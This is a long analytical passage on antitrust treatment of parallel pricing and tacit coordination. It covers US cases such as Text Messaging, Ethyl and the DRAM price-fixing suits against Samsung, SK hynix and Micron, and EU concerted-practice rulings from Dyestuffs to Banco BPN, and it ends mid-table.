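After three years of discovery, the customers lost at summary judgment. Judge Richard Posner (2015), in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, explained why the Seventh Circuit agreed with that result. The customers had relied mainly on two emails from Adrian Hurditch, a T-Mobile manager involved in pricing. One called the latest price increase opportunistic and "colusive", misspelling the word. The other said that other companies were raising their prices but that T-Mobile did not have to follow. If T-Mobile had agreed with its rivals to raise prices, it would have been under great pressure to do so. Nothing showed that Hurditch had communicated with employees of the other carriers. Hurditch had asked a colleague to delete some emails, but both testified that at least one of them criticised senior managers in emotional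 terms, which was a sufficient reason to want it deleted.

The carriers' records also supported an innocent explanation for raising prices while costs fell. Customers who sent many messages were moving to monthly plans, and those who still paid per message sent very few. Someone who sent four messages a month would pay only 20 cents more if the price rose from 5 cents to 10. Sprint estimated that its increase from 10 cents to 15 would cost the vast majority of these customers an average of 74 cents a month. Few people would switch carriers over that. Those who objected might buy a monthly plan from the same carrier, and T-Mobile calculated that it made $8.09 a month in profit on each customer who took its $9.99 unlimited plan.

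So each carrier could expect to gain from a higher price even if the others did not follow. T-Mobile's experience supported this. For most of the period it charged 5 cents less per message than Sprint but gained few customers, as one of its managers pointed out when proposing an increase. The four companies also raised their prices at different times, reaching 20 cents in ten separate steps, and AT&T waited several months to see whether Sprint's increase would annoy the public.

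Posner did not accept all of the carriers' arguments. They said that each had studied the increase separately and found it profitable, but conspirators might well commission separate studies as cover. He also doubted that the carriers would have risked prosecution to fix prices in a small and shrinking part of their business. This reasoning is less convincing, because executives have fixed the prices of minor products before.

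The customers' best evidence may have been a message in which an AT&T executive told the president of the trade association that its members tried not to surprise one another and tended to "give the group a heads up" before doing anything major. Posner gave this little weight because nothing showed what the companies had told one another at the meetings, and the price increases came well afterwards. A jury might have seen it differently, but the customers' lawyers did not emphasise the message. They named Hurditch more than 160 times in their main briefs and treated the rest of the circumstantial evidence almost as an afterthought.

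Posner listed other patterns that an economist might see as signs of collusion: a decline in the leading firms' combined market share, shares that hardly change among the leaders, or a surge in advertising and other non-price competition. These patterns would fit tacit coordination as well as an agreement, though the absence of all of them would count against both. The same court applied the distinction between tacit coordination and agreement in 2018, when it affirmed summary judgment for makers of containerboard, the material for cardboard boxes, in another price-fixing suit (Shearman, *Seventh Circuit Affirms District Court’s Grant Of Summary Judgment Of Class Action*).

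### Should tacit coordination be illegal?

The same high price is lawful if firms arrive at it independently and criminal if they agree on it. Donald Turner, a Harvard professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic defence of this position in *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962). He argued that an oligopolist who considers how rivals will react is behaving as rationally as a wheat farmer who takes the market price as given. A court could not sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals, because any manager setting a price has to think about them. The only clear order would be to charge no more than cost, which would make the judge a price regulator. Turner thought the problem was the small number of firms, and that any remedy should be to break them up.

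Posner, then a law professor, disagreed in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969). Drawing on Stigler's work, he pointed out that having few sellers doesn't automatically lead to high prices. To keep prices high, the sellers must find a common price, resist undercutting it and respond to anyone who does. These are deliberate choices, so a large enough penalty will change them. Posner also thought the word "agreement" could readily cover this conduct, because a firm that holds back output in the hope that its rivals will do the same is in effect making them an offer, which they accept by holding back too.

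Turner was right that an order to ignore rivals would be unworkable, but a fine for keeping prices high for years does not require such an order. The theory of repeated games supports Posner on deterrence. In the earlier example, each of three firms earned 12 per period by coordinating and 9 by competing. An expected penalty of more than 3 per period would make coordinating less profitable than competing for each firm, even if they had never communicated.

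Louis Kaplow, a Harvard professor, developed the most thorough case for such a rule in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013). Kaplow argued that liability should depend on whether firms succeeded in coordinating their prices, and that how they communicated should matter only as evidence. Under the present rule, firms in the markets where coordination is easiest are the hardest to convict because they need to communicate least, even though they may do the most harm. Fonseca and Normann's results partly support this criticism. Pairs kept prices fairly high without talking, which a ban on talking would not prevent. But groups of four did so only when they could talk, so a ban would have prevented nearly all of their coordination.

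By 2015 Posner had come to side with the existing law, writing in the text messaging opinion that Kaplow's proposal was not the law "and probably shouldn't be". If tacit coordination were illegal, a seller in a concentrated market would not know what price it could safely charge. It might have to prove that its price covered only its costs and a reasonable return, which would bring back much of the price regulation the United States had abandoned. A newcomer might also stay out of a concentrated market for fear that charging the going price would make it a tacit colluder. Posner also asked how a court would treat a firm that avoids offering discounts to its rivals' "sleepers", customers who never shop around, because it expects retaliation. Posner concluded that courts can forbid firms to agree not to compete, but that ordering firms to compete and deciding how vigorously they must do so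 is a different task.

Some of these objections can be answered. A rule could exempt newcomers, and economists can define the price a firm may charge as the one that short-sighted rivals would reach. Courts already estimate such a price when they calculate the damages a proven cartel owes, but a mistake there changes only how much guilty firms pay. Under Kaplow's rule, a mistake could condemn innocent firms. Porter and Ellison each studied the same railways, and their estimates of how hard the firms were competing differed widely. Until economists can measure conduct more reliably, courts have good reason to require some evidence of an agreement, even though this lets some harmful coordination go unpunished.

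### The Federal Trade Commission's wider power

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without proving an agreement under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which forbids "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court held in 1972 that this covers more than violations of the other antitrust statutes. The FTC has used Section 5 against invitations to collude that nobody accepted. In principle, it could also apply the law to facilitating practices, which are ordinary business practices that make tacit coordination easier. An order to stop one such practice would avoid Turner's objection, since a firm can obey it and still take its rivals into account.

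The FTC challenged four makers of lead additives for petrol, Ethyl, Du Pont, PPG and Nalco, without relying on an agreement among them. It objected to their practice of giving customers 30 days' notice of price increases and charging the same delivered price wherever the customer was. Ethyl and Du Pont also promised customers that nobody else would get a lower price, which makes discounting expensive. Suppose a firm sells one unit to each of 20 customers at a price of 100, and each unit costs 80 to make. If it wins another customer with a price of 95, it earns an extra 15. But if it has promised everyone its lowest price, it must also give up 5 on each of the other 20 sales, which leaves it 85 worse off. Its rivals can then be fairly confident that it won't offer the secret discounts Stigler discussed.

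In 1984, in *Ethyl*, the federal appeals court in New York set aside the FTC's order. It held that without an agreement, the agency must show some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. The additive makers could give such reasons. Ethyl had adopted the practices when it was the only manufacturer and had no rivals to coordinate with, and customers liked advance notice of price increases. The court also warned that the more the agency tried to break new ground by forbidding otherwise legitimate practices, "the closer must be our scrutiny" (quoted in Dagen, 2026, *The Curtain Rises Again On FTC Act Section 5*). Since almost any company can find a business reason for announcing prices early, the decision left the FTC with much less power over tacit coordination than the statute's wording suggests.

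The agency's view of its own power has changed several times since then. In 2015 it said that it would generally judge unfair methods of competition much as courts judge other antitrust cases, by weighing harm to competition against benefits. The FTC (2021) withdrew that statement, arguing that it had constrained the agency. In November 2022 the FTC issued a broader statement, which lists practices that facilitate tacit coordination as conduct it may challenge. This statement was still in effect in April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026), in which the business lobby criticised it as vague.

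The FTC still brings cases that rest on Section 5 alone, although many lawyers had expected it to retreat after the change of government. It has continued to do so even though its Republican chairman, Andrew Ferguson (2026), said in March in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the question of which methods are unfair "continues to bedevil the Commission, courts, and businesses". Under Ferguson, the agency settled with Express Scripts, a company that manages drug benefits for health plans, over a pricing system that allegedly favoured drugs with high list prices and large rebates. Dagen notes that the complaint alleged neither collusion nor monopolisation.

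In September 2026 another commissioner, Mark Meador, urged the FTC to use Section 5 in harder cases rather than choosing the easiest ones to win (Keith, 2026, *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*). By then the Supreme Court had struck down the limits on the president's power to remove commissioners, so the agency's priorities may follow the White House more closely. Recent cases have concerned drug prices and employment contracts, not rivals that raise prices together. A case against a facilitating practice would probably have to overcome *Ethyl*, which appeals judges have had little occasion to reconsider because companies have usually settled Section 5 cases since the 1980s.

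## The memory chip cases

Authorities or buyers have three times accused Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of conspiring over DRAM. The first case concerned a secret cartel that ran from 1998 to 2002, which several of its members admitted. Buyers sued over a second alleged conspiracy, from 2016 to 2018, but lost without seeing the companies' internal documents. Buyers have also sued over a third, which they say began in late 2022. That suit has survived its first challenge, but its allegations remain unproven.

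### A cartel that its members admitted

Ten producers took part in the first episode, including Samsung, Micron, Hynix (now SK hynix) and the German company Infineon. They shared secret information, mostly in pairs, to coordinate the prices they quoted to large computer makers, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010), which announced the European fines. The Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005) describes the scheme in the United States. Employees of rival firms discussed what to charge customers such as Dell, Apple and IBM, agreed on price levels and quoted accordingly. They then exchanged information about their sales to those customers to check compliance.

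By telephoning rivals, salespeople could check whether a customer had really received a lower offer, which dealt with Stigler's problem of secret discounts.

Infineon pleaded guilty in October 2004 and paid $160 million. Hynix followed in May 2005 with a fine of $185 million, and that October Samsung agreed to plead guilty and pay $300 million, at the time the second-largest criminal antitrust fine in US history. Four Infineon executives served prison terms of four to six months.

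Micron revealed the cartel to the European Commission in 2002, so it received full immunity from the European fines, which totalled €331 million. Infineon, Hynix, Samsung, Elpida and NEC cooperated later, and the Commission reduced their fines by 18% to 45% in return. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) lists Micron among the companies that pleaded guilty, but the Justice Department's announcement names only Infineon, Hynix and Samsung. The one Micron employee the announcement mentions, a regional sales manager, admitted withholding and altering documents that a grand jury had demanded from Micron in June 2002, the month the cartel ended.

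Leniency works against a cartel because any member can give evidence of the agreement in exchange for immunity. If the memory makers' later restraint was tacit, each firm had only watched its rivals and drawn its own conclusions, so no insider had an agreement to report.

### Slower growth from 2016 to 2018

By the second episode, the market had far fewer suppliers. The number of DRAM makers fell from eleven in 2012 to three in 2018, when Samsung had about half of the market and SK hynix and Micron about a quarter each, for a combined 96%. These figures come from a complaint by consumers, as Judge Jeffrey White of the federal court for northern California summarised it in *In re Dynamic Random Access Memory (DRAM) Indirect Purchaser Litigation* (2020). The consumers were indirect purchasers, meaning they had bought phones and computers containing DRAM, not the chips themselves.

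According to the complaint, the price of a chip fell from $2.50 to $1.00 between 2014 and 2016 as Samsung expanded faster than its rivals. In late 2015 Samsung began to stockpile chips, but Micron and SK hynix did not. Micron told investors in March 2016 that "we'd be foolish to be the first ones to take capacity off". Samsung restrained its supply again in the third quarter of 2016, and this time both rivals did the same a quarter later. The buyers estimate that the three companies sacrificed profits of $47 million, $30 million and $27 million by these moves. By the end of 2017 prices had risen by 350%, and all three companies had reported record revenues.

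Output never fell. The alleged plan was to let supply grow by 15–20% a year while the companies expected demand to grow by 20–25%. At the midpoints of those ranges, supply would have been about 4% short after one year and 6% short after 18 months. A 6% shortfall could multiply the price by 4.5 only if buyers hardly responded to price, with an elasticity of demand of about 0.04. Demand for memory is not very sensitive to price in the short run, but 0.04 is extremely low. It seems likely that demand also grew faster than the companies had expected, or that worried customers ordered more than they needed.

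In early 2018 Chinese competition officials opened an investigation into the price increases, and prices soon began to fall. The buyers alleged that Samsung had signed an agreement with the officials to moderate its increases. They took the fall in prices as a sign that a conspiracy had ended under scrutiny. White was not persuaded, because such an agreement would presumably have held prices down whether or not Samsung had conspired.

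### Eight plus factors and "follow the leader"

White accepted that the three companies had acted in parallel and that consumers had probably paid more as a result. The buyers still needed plus factors, and they relied on eight. White dismissed their first complaint, let them amend it, and dismissed the amended version for good in November 2020.

| Plus factor | What the buyers alleged | White's answer |
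|---|---|---|
| Price signalling | Samsung leaked its intention to raise prices to an analyst in early 2016 | Nothing showed that the rivals received the leak, and they moved only after Samsung had |
| Complex and unprecedented change | DRAM makers had previously cut production only when they were losing money | The change was simple and gradual, and the market had only recently become so concentrated |
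| Perilous supply cuts | Samsung lost market share, and all three gave up profits | Samsung had already cut supply alone in 2015 and was still the market leader |
| Public invitations and assurances | Micron praised discipline, and the others said they would not fight for market share | Firms that merely watched one another would have made the same remarks |
| Changed conduct | The companies competed hard before 2016 and again after the Chinese inquiry began | Concentration and Samsung's agreement with the Chinese officials could explain both changes |
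| Exchange of information | Employees could discuss future volumes at JEDEC, the industry's standards body | The buyers did not specify who had told whom what |
| Concentration | Three firms had 96% of the market | Concentration makes lawful parallel conduct more likely too |
| The earlier cartel | The companies had fixed prices before and still employed people who had taken part | This made a conspiracy likelier but was not enough, and the older market had more firms, which had more need to talk |

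White concluded that together these facts described a market leader that restrained supply in the hope that others would follow, and two rivals that did. US law permits this "follow the leader" strategy, although White acknowledged that it could harm consumers as much as a conspiracy. Courts tolerate it, White wrote, "not because there is no agreement, but because there is no remedy" short of controlling prices.

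A unanimous Ninth Circuit panel examined each plus factor and upheld the dismissal in 2022, according to *Making History*, an account by Samsung's lawyers at O'Melveny. The law firm Paul Weiss explained that the panel did not think the supply cuts were risky enough to suggest an agreement. The panel also found the companies' public statements insufficient, and it gave meetings at industry conferences no weight because the buyers had not identified what anyone exchanged there. The full court declined to reconsider the case that May (Simpson, 2022, *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers*).

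The risk of acting alone was the most important of these issues, and White's reasoning about it is sound but not conclusive. The alleged sacrifices totaled $104 million across three companies that were about to earn record revenues. A firm that can try a cut for a quarter at a cost of a few tens of millions doesn't need a promise from its rivals first. But Samsung's first attempt, in 2015, had failed, which gave it a reason to want some assurance before the second. The others waited a quarter before following, which is evidence against such an assurance but not decisive, since conspirators might stagger their cuts to look independent.

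### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

The third episode began with the production cuts of late 2022 and early 2023. This time SK hynix and Micron cut first, and Samsung, the market leader, followed. By Micron's reasoning in 2016, it would have been foolish for either company to go first. Either the slump had made cuts worthwhile for them anyway, or they had reason to expect Samsung to cut too.

Prices then recovered and, from 2025, rose far more steeply than in 2016 and 2017. The buyers in the current suit allege that prices rose 697% in 18 months, to almost eight times their starting level. TechSpot estimates that DRAM prices have more than quintupled since 2025. The two figures may cover different products or dates, but both are plausible given TrendForce's forecasts for the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, which together implied that contract prices would nearly triple in six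 months.

An increase on that scale soon reaches consumers. White noted in 2020 that DRAM allegedly made up 5% to 25% of the cost of a device's parts. In a computer with $400 of parts, including $40 of memory, a fivefold increase adds $160. Apple and other retailers had raised their prices by June 2026, according to Law360's *Major Chipmakers Sued For Price-Fixing Amid 'RAMpocalypse'*. *AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain* (Yu, 2026) reported that electronics manufacturers were also struggling, because they had to pay more for memory while fighting price wars in their own markets.

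On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses filed *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics* in northern California against the three companies. They are indirect purchasers, who usually can't recover damages under the Sherman Act, so they also rely on the laws of five states. Both sides agree that the state claims succeed or fail with the federal one. In September the companies asked the court to dismiss the suit as a "repackaged version" of the one the Ninth Circuit had rejected, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*.

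### What Judge Wise relied on

Judge Noël Wise disagreed and let the suit proceed on 14 November, LitNews reported. Judges in the earlier case had remarked that oligopolists "watch each other like hawks". Wise thought the chipmakers had acted like "hawks flying in formation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*. The ruling does not establish any of the buyers' allegations.

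Much of the complaint did not help the buyers. The companies had all moved production from conventional DRAM to HBM, but the buyers themselves alleged that HBM was more profitable when the move began, so each company had its own reason to switch. The buyers' claims about DDR3, an old generation of memory, failed because Micron had kept making it. The companies' remarks to investors were too similar to those the Ninth Circuit had already considered to help the buyers. The buyers gave more detail about industry conferences than the plaintiffs in the earlier case had, but Wise declined to rely on it because the 2022 decision, as Wise read it, allows almost no use of such evidence unless a complaint identifies what the rivals exchanged. Wise treated the market's concentration as neutral.

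Four sets of allegations did count. According to the complaint, all three companies signed long-term contracts to supply HBM, while Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused long-term contracts to major customers for conventional DRAM. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its 30-year-old consumer brand. None of the three expanded conventional production much, despite record prices. Wise considered these to be moves that, on the facts alleged, "no reasonable firm would make without a prior agreement". That is close to the Ninth Circuit's test for extreme action against self-interest in *Musical Instruments*.

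Samsung and Micron had also allegedly delayed or halted new DRAM plants. Wise compared this with a 1990 Ninth Circuit decision about oil refineries, which noted that a company can't readily reverse a change in capacity. That makes acting alone riskier.

The third set concerned DDR4, an older generation of memory. Between April and June 2025, while it was still widely used, all three companies announced that they would wind down mainstream DDR4 production. The companies replied that they had left on different timelines and feared Chinese competition. Wise pointed out that the complaint alleged three decisions in the same quarter and did not mention such a fear.

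Wise seems to have been most impressed by the allegation that in January 2026 all three companies began asking customers near-identical questions before supplying them. According to TechSpot, the questionnaires asked how customers planned to use the memory they had ordered. The companies said booming demand for AI was the obvious explanation, but Wise noted that the boom was years old by then. The buyers did not have to allege that the companies had exchanged the questions, because that would have required direct evidence of the agreement.

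The questionnaires are also the main difference between this case and the one in 2022. A company can easily copy a rival's slower growth by following its quarterly results. Three near-identical lists of questions are closer to the complex, simultaneous change that Souter said could make a conspiracy plausible.

### Testing the innocent explanation

Wise was right to regard the move to HBM as ambiguous. HBM can be worth making whatever rivals do, like the premium chip in the invented example in the section on economic tests. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM required about three times as many wafers as standard memory for the same amount of storage. If a company moves 20% of its wafers to HBM, its output of conventional memory falls by 20%, and its total output, including HBM, falls by about 13%. If three companies did this, they would create a serious shortage even if each acted independently.

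Suppose one wafer yields either three units of conventional memory, at a cost of 2, or one unit of HBM, at a cost of 3. These numbers are invented, except for the three-to-one ratio.

| Price of conventional memory | Price of HBM | Profit on a conventional wafer | Profit on an HBM wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 22 | 2 |
| 8 | 25 | 22 | 22 |

At the original prices, a company makes twice as much profit from HBM as from conventional memory. If the price of conventional memory doubles, conventional memory becomes twice as profitable as HBM. If it rises eightfold, the company should keep making HBM only if the HBM price has risen at least fivefold. Long-term HBM contracts could explain why a company did not switch back, since it had already promised the chips. They would not explain why it signed further contracts on similar terms after conventional prices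 had risen sharply. The dates and prices of the contracts therefore matter more than the fact that all three companies signed them.

That comparison is also incomplete, because it ignores how much a large company lowers prices by making more. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% increase in the world's DRAM supply lowers the price by 3.3%. Samsung, with a 39.4% share, would have to make about 2.5% more memory to cause that increase, and its revenue would fall by almost 1%. Micron, with 23.3%, would have to make 4.3% more, and its revenue would rise by almost 1% before the cost of the extra chips. So Samsung could have a good reason not to expand even if it ignored how its rivals would respond, while Micron's restraint would be harder to explain. If buyers were less sensitive to price than this, neither company would gain.

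Wise and White reached nearly opposite conclusions about the companies' decision to restrain supply while demand was rising. White thought it made sense in a market with three sellers, and that the record revenues confirmed this. Wise thought a company acting alone would be unlikely to pass up expansion at record prices. White's view fits the economics better as a general rule, but it does not apply equally to all three companies or to every product, and Wise was considering the restraint together with several other decisions.

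Some of those decisions had little effect on total supply. When Micron closes Crucial, it can sell the same chips to cloud companies, which may pay more. This hurts people who build their own computers, but it doesn't reduce global DRAM output. Refusing a long-term contract also changes the terms of sale rather than the quantity. A seller that expects prices to keep rising has a reason to refuse regardless of what its rivals do, although one that fears another slump should want to lock in a record price.

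The companies' best explanation for delaying plants is that they fear another slump, since a plant that opens after the AI boom ends could lose money for years. Jim Handy, a semiconductor analyst, expects memory to stay scarce until 2029 if companies keep investing in AI, but warns that the market could weaken if that spending falls. Lee (2026) reported these views in *Musk's criticism of Samsung, SK's memory chip pricing*, after Elon Musk complained about Samsung's and SK hynix's prices.

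Handy also argued that a supplier charging less than its competitors would quickly sell out to the first buyers and have nothing left for the rest. This is a good response to Musk, since any seller with too few chips will charge what buyers are willing to pay, but it does not address the plaintiffs' allegation that the companies caused the scarcity.

Chinese entry gives some support to both sides. Handy names CXMT in DRAM and YMTC in flash storage as growing threats to the established makers. The three established makers allegedly had more than 91% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and TrendForce put their share at 87.6% in the second quarter of 2026. If the two figures are comparable, a newcomer was expanding while the others held back. A conspiracy to restrict supply is less attractive when an outsider can take the business. But CXMT's growth also suggests that at least one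 company found it worthwhile to produce more, although a newcomer trying to establish itself may accept returns that Samsung would not.

Chinese competition is also a sensible reason to abandon DDR4, where a newcomer can most easily catch up, but it does not explain why three companies decided to do so in the same quarter. A company that knew its two main rivals were leaving would normally want to stay a little longer and charge the remaining customers more. The companies could not win by citing Chinese competition in November because the buyers had left it out of their complaint, but the companies can still support this explanation with evidence later.

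The suppliers also had an innocent reason to send the questionnaires. In a shortage, customers often order the same chips from several suppliers in the hope that one will deliver, so each supplier wants to know how much memory a customer really needs. Wise's point that the AI boom was years old doesn't fully rebut this explanation, because the shortage became acute only in late 2025, just before the questions appeared. The shortage can't explain why the questions were nearly the same, but one company might have copied another's form after a customer passed it on, or all three might have adapted a common template.

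### The evidence that would decide the case

Earlier drafts of the questionnaires, and the emails they were attached to, should make it fairly easy to establish who wrote the questions first and how the other companies got them. If a customer forwarded the form, the buyers' strongest allegation would be much weaker. If a sales manager at one memory maker sent it to another, the buyers would have direct evidence of contact about how to treat customers, though they would still have to connect that contact to the supply of chips.

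The companies' internal forecasts from the time would be more useful than any estimates economists could reconstruct from prices. They would show how much each company expected to earn from a wafer of HBM and from a wafer of conventional memory, and whether those expectations changed when prices rose sharply. They would also show whether a company expected delaying a plant to be profitable only if the other two companies also held back capacity. If so, the buyers would need to find out why its managers expected the others to do that.

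For DDR4, the dates of the internal decisions matter more than the dates of the announcements. Three companies that had each planned their exit years earlier might announce it in the same quarter because the first announcement made it easier for the others to tell their customers. A company that had planned to continue production but changed its plan after hearing privately from a rival would be in a much worse position.

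The buyers may still not find the evidence they need. The text messaging customers also got past a motion to dismiss, then lost after three years of discovery. Samsung and SK hynix have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for their part in the earlier cartel, so their managers have since had good reason to avoid incriminating exchanges.

Competition authorities can search for documents without waiting for a private suit. On 15 July 2026, South Korean prosecutors raided the local offices of Rambus, Montage and Renesas (Hsiao, 2026, *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas*). They suspected the companies of fixing the prices of memory interface chips, which carry data between processors and DRAM. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron buy these chips, so in this inquiry they are possible victims rather than suspects. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *涉嫌“串通价格”：中国半导体企业澜起科技遭韩国调查* (2026),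 the three suppliers have more than 93% of their market, and prosecutors seized phones and company documents.

In *Garciaguirre*, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have until 7 December 2026 to file their answers, in which they must admit or deny each allegation. Wise will hold the first case management conference on 12 January 2027.

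## How European and Asian competition law treats parallel conduct

The buyers in *Garciaguirre* must prove that the memory makers agreed to restrict supply. Under Article 101 of the EU treaty, it would be enough to prove a concerted practice, meaning contact through which rivals knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. The difference matters most when one firm tells another its plans and neither promises anything. South Korea, Japan and China also have rules for such cases, but they divide the burden of proof differently.

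### Dyes and sugar

Between 1964 and 1967, Europe's main dye producers raised their prices three times by uniform percentages. The European Commission fined ten of them. One, the French company Francolor, appealed, arguing that the Commission had mistaken conscious parallelism for a concerted practice and that the producers had simply followed a price leader.

The European Court of Justice rejected the appeal in *SA française des matières colorantes (Francolor) v Commission of the European Communities* (1972), one of a group of rulings known as *Dyestuffs*. It saw the producers cooperating more closely with each of three rounds of price increases. In January 1964 Ciba's Italian subsidiary announced a 15% increase with immediate effect, and the other producers in Italy followed within two or three days. That October BASF announced an increase eleven weeks before it took effect, which gave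 the others time to react. In August 1967 all the fined producers except Italy's ACNA met in Basel, where Geigy said it would raise its prices by 8% on 16 October. The others then announced increases for the same date.

The Court held that parallel behaviour can be strong evidence of a concerted practice if it leads to conditions that are abnormal for the market, but is not itself a concerted practice. About ten producers supplied 80% of Europe's dyes. Each made more than a thousand products, their costs differed greatly, and prices varied between five national markets. The Court found it hardly conceivable that they would independently raise prices at the same time, in the same countries and for the same range of dyes. The producers' advance announcements had removed the uncertainty about when, where and by how much prices would rise.

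The Basel meeting is good evidence that the producers acted in concert, but the case for 1964 rests on little more than how quickly and uniformly they raised prices. In Italy, ACNA refused to raise its prices in 1965, so the other producers dropped their own increases. The Court thought this tended to confirm concerted action, though firms that merely watched one another would probably have done the same.

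*Suiker Unie and Others v Commission* (1975) concerned sugar producers accused of protecting one another's national markets. A Belgian producer, for example, had channelled exports to the Netherlands towards particular buyers and required its dealers to do the same. The Court held that a concerted practice does not require an actual plan. Each firm must decide its policy independently. It may "adapt intelligently" to what its rivals do or are likely to do, but it may not contact them, directly or indirectly, to influence their conduct or disclose its own intentions, if the contact is meant to create abnormal competitive conditions or does create them. The Court rejected the charge concerning Italy because Italian regulation had left the producers little room to compete.

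### How experts explained the price of wood pulp

In 1984 the Commission found that 40 producers of wood pulp and three trade associations had coordinated their prices, and it fined 36 of them. The producers announced their prices every quarter, often at almost the same time, and their announced prices were identical from the third quarter of 1979 to the third quarter of 1981. The Commission also had telexes mentioning contacts, but the Court disregarded them because the Commission could not say which producers had colluded in which period.

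In *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), usually called *Wood Pulp II*, the Court held that announcing prices to customers was not an infringement in itself, because a producer making an announcement could not be sure what its rivals would do. The announcements might still have been evidence of earlier collusion, so the Court appointed experts to examine whether the market could have produced the same pattern without collusion.

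The experts found that paper makers had asked for the announcements after the Second World War. Pulp accounted for 50–75% of the cost of paper, so paper makers wanted early notice of the most they would have to pay. They could still negotiate a lower price if the market weakened. News of an announcement spread within days, sometimes hours. Paper makers bought from several producers and told each what the others were charging. Some producers also bought pulp from rivals for their own paper mills, and some sales agents worked for several producers at once.

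To explain why the prices were the same, the experts considered what would happen to a producer that changed its price alone. In an invented example, a producer sells 100 units at a price of 10, and each unit costs 6 to make.

| The producer's price | What its rivals do | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stay at 10 | 100 | 400 |
| 11 | Stay at 10 and take its customers | 50 | 250 |
| 9 | Also cut to 9 | 102 | 306 |
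| 11, during a shortage | Also raise to 11, having no spare pulp to sell | 98 | 490 |

In normal times the producer does best to keep its price unchanged, even if demand weakens a little. This fits 1975 and 1976, when stocks grew but nobody cut prices. During a shortage it can safely raise its price, as producers did from late 1978. The experts attributed the 1977 price collapse to stagnant demand and to the end of a Swedish subsidy for storing pulp, which released large stocks onto the market.

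Several facts also counted against a cartel. Producers outside the alleged cartel supplied 40% of the pulp used in the Community, enough to undermine any attempt to keep prices high. Market shares shifted, and there were no production quotas. The Commission replied that the outsiders had merely followed the others' prices. But it had treated identical announcements as proof of collusion, so by its own reasoning it should have accused the outsiders too.

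The Court held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is "the only plausible explanation" for it. Other explanations were plausible in this case, so the Court annulled the finding on announced prices. It did find concertation among members of an American export association, who had met to agree recommended prices and had promised to give notice before departing from them, even though they sometimes ignored the recommended price.

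According to the experts, pulp producers kept prices up during weak demand partly because each expected the others to match any cut. The Court accepted this as an innocent explanation, although it didn't show that prices were competitive and many economists would call it tacit coordination. The test is also very demanding for authorities. In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, one rare fact raised the chance of an agreement to 71%, yet the remaining 29% could easily leave room for a plausible innocent explanation. But the test applies only when the authority relies on conduct alone. In *PVC II* (1999), the EU's lower court confirmed that firms cannot defeat documentary proof of collusion merely by offering another plausible explanation for their prices.

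### The presumption that firms use what they learn

Once the Commission proves contact between firms, the burden of proof changes considerably. A concerted practice has three elements: the firms concert with one another, they act on the market, and the concertation causes that conduct. In *Anic* and *Hüls*, two 1999 rulings about meetings between plastics producers, the Court made the causal link much easier to prove by presuming that a firm which takes part in concertation and stays in the market takes account of what it learned from its rivals.

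Hüls argued that this reversed the burden of proof and that nothing showed it had acted on the discussions. The European Court of Justice replied that the Commission had proved the company's participation, so Hüls had to prove that the concertation had no influence whatsoever on its own conduct. Alternatively, a firm can contest the concertation itself by showing that it told its rivals it was attending in a different spirit from theirs. Keeping quiet at the meeting is not enough. (In *Eturas*, a 2016 case about an online booking system, the Court accepted some other ways to rebut the presumption.)

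The presumption makes economic sense because a manager can't forget a rival's plans after hearing them. In the earlier chip example, a firm needed to believe there was at least a 44% chance that its rivals would follow before making an irreversible move. If both rivals privately said they would, its estimate would surely rise above that, even if it had already been leaning towards the move. It is therefore very hard for a firm to prove that the conversation made no difference, and sometimes it may be unable to prove this even when it is true.

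In *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), the Court applied the presumption to a single meeting. On 13 June 2001, representatives of mobile operators in the Netherlands discussed cutting the commission they paid dealers for signing up subscribers, with effect from about 1 September. The country had five networks, and by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index their market was about as concentrated as the DRAM market is today. The operators argued that no company would base its conduct on one meeting. The Court replied that one meeting could be enough to coordinate a single change on a single date, although a complicated cartel might need regular meetings.

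The Court did not accept Vodafone's further defence that market conditions would have led operators to cut commissions anyway. An information exchange that can remove uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of a change has an anticompetitive object, so an authority need not prove that it affected prices. In the EU, firms can therefore cite a common shock to explain parallel conduct, but not to excuse discussing their responses with rivals in advance.

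*Banco BPN* (2024) extended this reasoning to information exchanges that were not part of a wider cartel. Portugal's competition authority had fined 14 banks a total of €225 million for exchanging information over more than ten years, according to the European Court of Justice's *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024). LexBlog explains that an exchange is "standalone" when it is the only conduct alleged, so the authority does not have to connect it to another anticompetitive practice.

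Every month, the banks had shared their current and future credit spreads (the margins they added to a reference interest rate), risk parameters and individual lending volumes. *Autonomer Informationsaustausch als bezweckte Wettbewerbsbeschränkung* (Wingerter, 2024) summarises the ruling as holding that such an exchange restricts competition by object in concentrated markets with barriers to entry. The Court limited this conclusion to cases where the banks had exchanged at least the spreads they intended to charge in future. It left the final decision to the Portuguese courts. The competition court upheld the fines, but in February 2025 the Lisbon Court of Appeal ruled that the limitation period had expired.

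By the same reasoning, memory makers that privately shared their production plans each month could break EU law even if nobody could show that they produced less as a result.

### The burden of proof in Europe and the United States

| What the evidence shows | United States, Sherman Act | European Union, Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel conduct alone | Not enough | Enough only if concertation is the only plausible explanation |
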